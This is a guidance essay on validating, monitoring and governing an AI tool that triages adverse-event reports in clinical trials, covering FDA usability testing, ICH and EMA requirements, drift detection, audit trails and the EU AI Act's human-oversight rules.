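A team should look for basic design faults, such as a misplaced button, before it runs a 16-person simulation. FDA calls tests on an unfinished design formative evaluation. They can be as simple as a walk-through in which a colleague tries a task, thinks aloud and explains what is confusing. Five people is a sensible starting number. A problem that affects half of all users has a 97% chance of appearing at least once among five, but one that affects a tenth of them has only a 41% chance. Small tests are therefore good for finding common faults with little effort, but poor for estimating how often a fault will occur, partly because, as FDA warns, the participants may be unusually well trained or careful.

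The final test, which FDA calls human factors validation, uses the finished screen and includes every critical task. FDA generally recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or have different expertise that could affect how they use the product. Safety officers and medical monitors would count as two groups, so a team following this advice needs at least 30 people. Few trials have 15 medical monitors, so the team may have to borrow some from the sponsor's other trials or from a contractor.

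FDA does not want a manufacturer's employees as test participants, except in rare cases where all users are necessarily employees. That exception could cover a tool that a sponsor builds for its own safety department, but anyone who helped design the screen should still not take part in the final test.

Fifteen people are enough to find many design faults, since an error that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once. They are too few to prove that an error is rare. If all 15 succeed at a task they do once, the true failure rate could still be 18%. This matters less because FDA uses the results mainly to trace each error to its cause. FDA also wants a record of close calls, in which someone makes an error but recovers before it causes harm. For example, a safety officer might leave an unflagged report in the queue, then go back to it because the words "abnormal bloods"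 bother her. She corrects her mistake, but another officer may not.

If the final test reveals a serious error, FDA requires the developer to make a change and test again, rather than promise more training or a better design in the next version. The new test can be limited to the parts that the change affects. A trial team whose tool is not a medical device does not have to follow this rule, but it should, because warnings and training gave only limited protection in the experiments described earlier.

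Even a good simulation cannot reproduce the first weeks of real use. Before then, a team can run the tool in shadow mode, where it scores new reports but nobody acts on its outputs. This tests the tool's accuracy on the trial's own reports, but not how people make decisions with it.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early live studies, in which a small number of people use a tool and their decisions affect real patients. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped choose its 27 items (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). The guideline is for tools that support clinical decisions, but most of it also fits tools used in a sponsor's safety department.

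DECIDE-AI treats users as study participants alongside patients, because a user's experience can change how well the tool works. Researchers should report learning curves, which plot users' performance against their experience with the tool, or explain why they did not measure them. A safety team could plot the share of unflagged cases that reviewers catch each month of use. The experts also wanted researchers to study human factors again once the tool is live, even after thorough simulations, because some problems appear only in live use. Developers may improve the tool during such a study if they do so safely and report the changes.

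A comparison group is optional at this stage, since early studies are usually too small to show whether a tool improves results. The experts left out users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues also stress that a study can follow the guideline and still be badly designed, because the guideline covers only what researchers should report. The safety team should write its plan for the first live weeks before the trial starts, including who will reread unflagged reports and when the team will go back to working without the tool.

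### Pass, redesign or reject

The FDA asks developers to define success for each task before the test. Setting criteria early matters at least as much for a safety team, because people who have spent a year on a tool will justify even an omission rate of 50%. The statistician can draft the criteria, the medical monitor and an investigator can comment on them, and the head of drug safety should sign them before the first session. The limits below are examples, and a team with a more dangerous drug would choose stricter ones. The last column applies them to the invented results.

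| Measure | Pass | Redesign and retest | Reject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission rate, compared with work without the tool | Up to 5 points higher | 6 to 30 points higher | Over 30 points higher | 19 points higher: redesign |
| Commission rate, compared with work without the tool | Up to 10 points higher | 11 to 30 points higher | Over 30 points higher | 9 points higher: pass |
| Correct flags rejected | Up to 5% | 6% to 15% | Over 15% | 4%: pass |
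| Correct escalation, compared with work without the tool | Up to 5 points lower | 6 to 30 points lower | Over 30 points lower | 15 points lower: redesign |
| Can explain a missing flag | 14 or more of 16 | 8 to 13 | Fewer than 8 | 9: redesign |
| Estimated share of all cases missed | Lower than without the tool, even at 68% sensitivity | Lower only at 90% sensitivity | No lower at 90% sensitivity | 19% against 24%: pass |

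One result in the "reject" column is enough to reject the tool, and one in the "redesign" column is enough to delay it, however good the other results are. The team should correct the hypothetical tool's wording before starting, even though the tool would reduce missed cases overall. The wording is easy to change, and until someone changes it, the people whose reactions the tool misses bear the harm. The table omits speed and satisfaction because neither should make up for a missed reaction.

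The team also has to limit how many times it retests the tool. In a study of this size, a tool that really raises the omission rate by 15 points has about a 12% chance of passing that row by luck, even if the judgements are independent. Its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 32%. The signed criteria should therefore allow perhaps two retests, each with new reports and new participants, and require the team to keep the results of every attempt. If the tool fails the last retest, the trial starts without it.

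## Governing the tool while the trial runs

A tool that passes every test can still become unsafe months later. Its vendor may replace the model, sites in a new country may write their reports differently, or the only person who knows how to switch it off may leave. Somebody has to notice such changes and have the authority to act on them.

### Naming the people responsible

ICH asks the sponsor to keep a record of the important computerised systems in a trial. For each system, the record should cover its use, functions, connections and validation status (whether anyone has shown that it works as intended), and who is responsible for managing it. The table shows a suggested division of duties for the hypothetical triage tool. In a real trial, each entry would give a person's name and phone number, because an entry such as "Drug Safety Department" doesn't tell staff whom to call on a Saturday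 night.

| Duty | Who | Deputy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the tool and its statement of use | Head of drug safety | Senior safety physician | Cannot pass this duty to the vendor |
| Approve a new threshold | Head of drug safety | Senior safety physician | Only after the statistician has counted hits and false alarms |
| Enter the new threshold in the software | Engineer | Second engineer | Only with the signed approval |
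| Review overrides and missed cases | Safety lead | Medical monitor from another trial | Does not review their own decisions |
| Pause the tool | Any safety officer on duty | Not needed | Tells the head of drug safety the same day |
| Restart the tool | Head of drug safety | Senior safety physician | Only after someone has written down the cause |
| Run the manual process | Safety lead | Senior safety officer | Follows the fallback in the statement of use |

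Approving a threshold and entering it are separate duties because an engineer who could do both might raise the threshold to stop complaints about false alarms. The software should enforce this separation. ICH expects access permissions to match each person's duties and the blinding arrangements, and expects the sponsor to revoke permissions that people no longer need.

Pausing the tool should be easier than restarting it. If it suddenly stops flagging anything while the head of drug safety is on a flight, a safety officer should be able to pause it without waiting for permission. Staff can sort reports by hand, so an unnecessary pause adds a few hours of work, whereas restarting a faulty tool could leave an urgent report unread.

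ICH also expects contingency procedures for system failures, so that people can still reach data essential to participants' safety. When the triage tool is unavailable, staff sort reports by the investigator's marking and then by time of arrival. Reports that arrive during the outage have no score, and the screen must label them "Not assessed" once the tool is working again, or staff will mistake them for reports the tool did not flag. Staff may also be out of practice at manual sorting, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have been at working unaided. Working without the tool one morning a month would keep staff in practice and show how long manual sorting takes.

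### Why the sponsor and investigator remain responsible

Under the ICH guideline, a sponsor may transfer tasks to a service provider, such as a software vendor, but remains ultimately responsible for protecting participants and for the reliability of the data. Any task the agreement does not specifically transfer stays with the sponsor. If the contract requires the vendor to "maintain" the tool but does not mention looking for missed cases, the sponsor has to look for them. The sponsor must also oversee important work that the vendor subcontracts, which matters if the vendor's product sends each narrative to a language model run by another company.

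Under ICH guidance, sponsors should have access to the provider's procedures and performance figures, and the provider should report incidents that might affect participants' safety. For a machine-learning tool, the contract should also require notice before any change to the model and let the sponsor keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

Inspectors may want more than the vendor is willing to release. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) states that regulators may ask for a model's full architecture, development logs and training data. They may do so if errors could endanger patients or substantially affect a regulatory decision, and EMA has not already qualified the method for that use. A sponsor should find out before signing a contract whether the vendor would provide these.

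Investigators also remain responsible for participants' medical care and for the work they delegate. ICH expects them to review trial data promptly, including results from a central laboratory, so they still have to read laboratory results even if the sponsor's software checks them for anomalies. In the earlier example of the patient whose bilirubin kept doubling, the sponsor would have to explain why its software classified the values as normal, and the investigator would have to explain why nobody at the site had read them.

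A hospital may have its own AI tools, such as one that raises alerts in its electronic health records. If such a system holds source records for the trial, ICH expects the sponsor to assess during site selection whether it is fit for that purpose. Who pays compensation after an injury depends on national law and the contracts.

### What to record

An inspector or a colleague may need to reconstruct a decision a year later. ICH wants systems to keep the first entry and every later change, with the reason for the change where appropriate, and to record users' actions as well as data. Times must be unambiguous, nobody should disable the audit trail, and people must be able to interpret it. The table applies these requirements to the liver injury described earlier, assuming the monitor records her own view first and can see the dosing record.

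| Item | Entry | What it helps someone find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Causality tool 3.0 | Whether other decisions relied on the same faulty version |
| Input | Narrative received 17 April; no dosing record | What the model could not have known |
| First judgement | "Possible", 20 April, 09:12 UTC | What she thought before the tool could influence her |
| Output | "Unlikely related", with its explanation, displayed 09:13 UTC | Exactly what she saw |
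| Final judgement | "Possible", 09:16 UTC | Whether the tool changed her mind |
| Reason | "Dose doubled 12 days before onset" | Whether she used a fact from the source |
| User | The medical monitor's name | Whom to ask |

The software can fill in most of these entries. It should store the output, not just the means of reproducing it, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. It should also record when the tool gave no output. If the log includes anything that could reveal treatment, the restrictions on unblinded outputs apply to the log too.

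The times help find careless review, but they need some interpretation. If a monitor accepts a suggestion 20 seconds after opening a report that takes ten minutes to read, she probably did not read the report, unless she had already read it on paper.

### What a 99% acceptance rate means

The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that reviewers leave unchanged, and the override rate is the share they change. Software can calculate both automatically, so they tend to appear in monthly reports, but neither measures appropriate reliance. The next table compares two invented teams that each receive 1,000 suggestions about whether a report is urgent.

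| | Good tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions that reviewers reject | 10 | 10 |
| Suggestions that reviewers accept | 990 | 990 |
| Acceptance rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong suggestions that reviewers accept | 0 | 90 |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 50 accepted suggestions | 0 | 4 to 5 |

To tell the two teams apart, someone has to reassess a random sample of reports whose suggestions were accepted, without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision. Reassessing 50 reports at ten minutes each takes about eight hours. If the second team's reviewers are letting 90 errors through, a sample of 50 has less than a 1% chance of containing none of them. But even if the sample contains no errors, up to about 6% of the accepted suggestions could still be wrong.

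A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may be poor or reviewers may be refusing good advice, as some of the intensive care physicians may have done. The sample should therefore include some rejected suggestions. Managers should not set a target for either rate, because reviewers can meet it without reading any more carefully.

Sampling works less well for causality assessments, because a second physician who disagrees with the first is not necessarily right. The second physician can still check the facts behind a decision, such as whether the dose was constant.

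If a tool rarely makes errors, the sample may contain none, so it can't show how reviewers handle them. Seeded errors can be used to test this, but not in the live database, where an invented event could end up in the trial's results and a deliberately wrong output could delay a real report. It is safer to give reviewers a few closed reports from earlier trials each month in a separate practice queue. Reviewers will know they are practising, so they will probably do somewhat better than in their everyday work.

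### Noticing drift

Drift is a change over time in the incoming reports, or in what counts as a true case, that makes a model perform worse. It can start when a new country joins the trial, the sponsor redesigns the report form, or many participants get influenza in winter. EMA expects the team to define acceptable performance in advance and to monitor performance to detect drift early. It suggests classifying a routine sample by hand or using test data from an external quality control programme.

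The quickest sign of a problem is a change in the number of flags, because staff can count them without knowing which reports should have been flagged. The triage tool normally flags about 45 of 200 reports a month, and chance alone would keep the count between roughly 33 and 57 in 19 months out of 20. A month with 20 flags is therefore a reason to check whether something has changed. A steady count doesn't prove that the tool is working properly, since it could be flagging the wrong 45 reports.

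Counting missed cases is more informative but slower. The triage tool's statement of use requires the team to stop using the tool if it misses three or more urgent reports in a month. With ten urgent reports a month and an unchanged sensitivity of 90%, there is a 7% chance of reaching that limit in any one month and a 58% chance of reaching it at least once in a year. If the sensitivity falls to 70%, there is a 62% chance of reaching it in the first month and an 85% chance within two. These figures assume that the team finds every miss.

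Reaching the limit is therefore a good reason to pause the tool and read the missed reports, but not to abandon it. If all three came from sites with the new report form, the team has found a fault to repair. If they have nothing in common, the misses may be due to chance. The statistician can add a quarterly limit of seven misses among 30 urgent reports. An unchanged tool would reach it by chance in under 3% of quarters, while one whose sensitivity had fallen to 70% would reach it in 84%. The quarterly limit gives fewer false alarms, but the team might wait three months for an answer, so it should keep the monthly limit too.

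ICH takes a similar approach to risks in the trial as a whole. Where relevant, the sponsor sets acceptable ranges in advance, and a result outside them leads to an evaluation of whether there is a systemic problem. The sponsor describes important departures from these ranges in the clinical trial report.

### Updates during the trial

Some models keep learning from new data while in use, which is called incremental learning. In late-stage pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approving a drug, EMA does not accept incremental learning in models that transform, analyse or interpret trial data. The team must freeze the parameters of such a model and describe the model in the statistical analysis plan. To make any change during the trial, the team must contact the regulator to amend that plan. Once a drug is on the market, EMA allows incremental learning in tools that classify adverse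 event reports or score their severity, as long as the company validates and monitors them.

A safety tool in a trial falls somewhere between these two cases. The strict rule seems to apply if the tool determines which events count towards the trial's main outcome, but probably not if it only orders the sponsor's reading queue. Even then, freezing the model between planned updates is sensible, because a model that learns from the monitor's decisions can also learn her mistakes. Each time she accepts a wrong "unlikely related" label, she adds another example of that error to the model's training data.

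A drawback of freezing the tool is that a known fault stays in place until the next update. If the fault is dangerous, the team should pause the tool or have staff manually sort the affected kind of report. The team should then run the corrected version in shadow mode before using it.

When an update arrives, the engineer should run both versions on the same old reports. Suppose each version of the expedited-reporting flag finds 18 of 20 SUSARs, but the new one catches the two the old one missed and misses two others. Sensitivity is still 90%, but reviewers who have learned to look for "abnormal bloods" are now looking for the wrong thing. If the versions disagree on 40 reports in total, someone can read them all in less than seven hours. If the new version fails its test and the developers revise it, EMA wants a completely new test set for the next attempt.

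ICH expects the team to validate changes in proportion to their risk and to consider both existing and new data. This may mean running the new version of the tool on earlier reports and reading any that it flags for the first time. The table gives a reasonable starting point for different types of change.

| Change | Retesting | Staff training | Formal amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair that should not affect outputs | Confirm identical outputs on old reports | None | None |
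| New threshold | Recount hits and false alarms | Explain the change and replace the label | Only if the protocol states the threshold |
| New wording on the screen | Test with users | Short explanation | None |
| Retrained or replaced model | Test on new reports, then with users | Practise on its new kinds of error | Usually none |
| New input, such as the dosing record | Test the connection, the model and the blinding | Explain what the tool can now use | Usually none |
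| Tool begins to influence participants' doses | Full test | Train site staff as well | Protocol amendment |
| Change to a model that defines the main outcome | Full test | Train everyone who uses it | Statistical analysis plan, after contact with the regulator |

The ICH guideline requires an ethics committee to approve a protocol change before it takes effect, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard or, where local rules allow, is purely administrative. An update to the triage tool would not normally need approval, because the protocol is unlikely to specify the order in which the sponsor reads reports. But if a protocol bases each participant's next dose on an algorithm's liver score, changing the score's threshold changes participants' treatment.

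### What regulators ask for

The ICH guideline is the main standard for software that runs during a trial, and EMA confirms that AI in trials should meet it. Its principles and main annex have applied in the EU since July 2025. A second annex, which covers trials that take place partly outside the investigator's clinic or use data from routine care, takes effect there in January 2027.

The ten principles that FDA and EMA published in January 2026 are much less detailed. They call for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation, traceable documentation, and plain-language information for users about a tool's performance, limitations and updates. They also call for an assessment of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, so a vendor's accuracy figures would not be enough on their own. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for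 AI in Drug Development* that the principles are not formal guidance, though the firm expects them to influence future guidance.

FDA plans more specific guidance. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reported in July that FDA's drug centre had added a supplement on AI to its list of guidance for the year. The supplement would cover software assurance, which means checking that software is suitable for its intended use, for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. FDA does not have to follow the list. Its existing guidance on software assurance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), covers software used to make medical devices and manage their quality. It was not written for trials, but a trial team can borrow its risk-based approach.

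### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its rules on human oversight mention automation bias. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. A provider is usually the company that develops the system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. A sponsor that builds its own tool may be both.

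The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Safety officers may not remove the triage tool's flags, but the medical monitor can still disregard a flag after reading the report and deciding that it isn't urgent.

These duties cover only high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, which includes sorting patients in emergency care but not sorting a sponsor's reports. Others are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the laws in Annex I and need an outside body's assessment, as many medical devices do. A laboratory alert that advises an investigator to stop treatment could therefore be high-risk, while the triage tool probably isn't. The law firm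 Simmons & Simmons expects that the high-risk rules will not cover most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines (*The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, 2026).

A trial tool might also qualify for a research exemption. Hannes Snellman, another law firm, reproduces the Act's text, which excludes AI built specifically for scientific research and development and put into use only for that purpose. A sponsor that built a model for one trial and uses it nowhere else could reasonably claim this exemption. A vendor that sells the same triage product for trials and for marketed drugs probably could not, because research is not the product's only purpose. Using a general product in research does not exempt it. It is less clear how regulators will treat a tool that protects participants in a research study but produces no research findings.

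The Act also exempts research, testing and development work on AI systems themselves. This exemption should cover a simulation with old reports before the tool goes into use, but the argument for it is weak once the tool affects the care of real participants.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The online legal reference *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A trial that starts this year may still be running then, so a sponsor whose tool could be a medical device should settle its classification now.

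### Does mandatory oversight protect participants or shift the blame?

Critics of mandatory human oversight argue that it can protect companies more than patients. Suppose a medical monitor with forty reports to read accepts the tool's incorrect rating of "unlikely related", and another participant is injured. The vendor can point to a contract requiring a physician to review every output, and the sponsor can point to her signature. She gets the blame, although she did not choose the tool, its interface or the number of reports. The next monitor works under the same conditions.

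The experiments described earlier support part of this criticism, since trained professionals often followed wrong outputs. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that the duty to make people aware of automation bias would be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The forty reports would be part of that context. General warnings had little effect on assisted work in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, so awareness may not help much anyway.

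The law does not place these duties on the reviewer. Under Article 14, the provider has to build oversight into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and under the ICH guideline the sponsor remains responsible regardless of who signs. The right to overrule or stop a tool also gives staff some protection against a manager who wants them to follow it. Without any human check, nobody would be in a position to catch a participant's reaction that the tool missed. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, so even imperfect oversight can be worth having.

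This reply is convincing only if the sponsor measures whether oversight works. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias and still have reviewers who notice almost nothing. The checked samples and practice queue would reveal this. If reviewers catch only a quarter of the seeded errors, the sponsor knows before anyone is hurt that the review is failing, and can't plausibly blame a later miss on one person's lapse.

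The way a sponsor investigates a miss also affects who gets the blame. ICH requires sponsors to look for the root cause of breaches of the protocol, the rules or good clinical practice that significantly affect participants. A sponsor should do the same for any serious miss that involves the tool, starting with what the screen displayed, what the tool had not received and how many reports were waiting. In the liver case, if the sponsor concluded only that "the monitor failed to check the dose", it would probably order another training course. Asking why she had to check the dose from memory would lead the sponsor to connect the dosing record.
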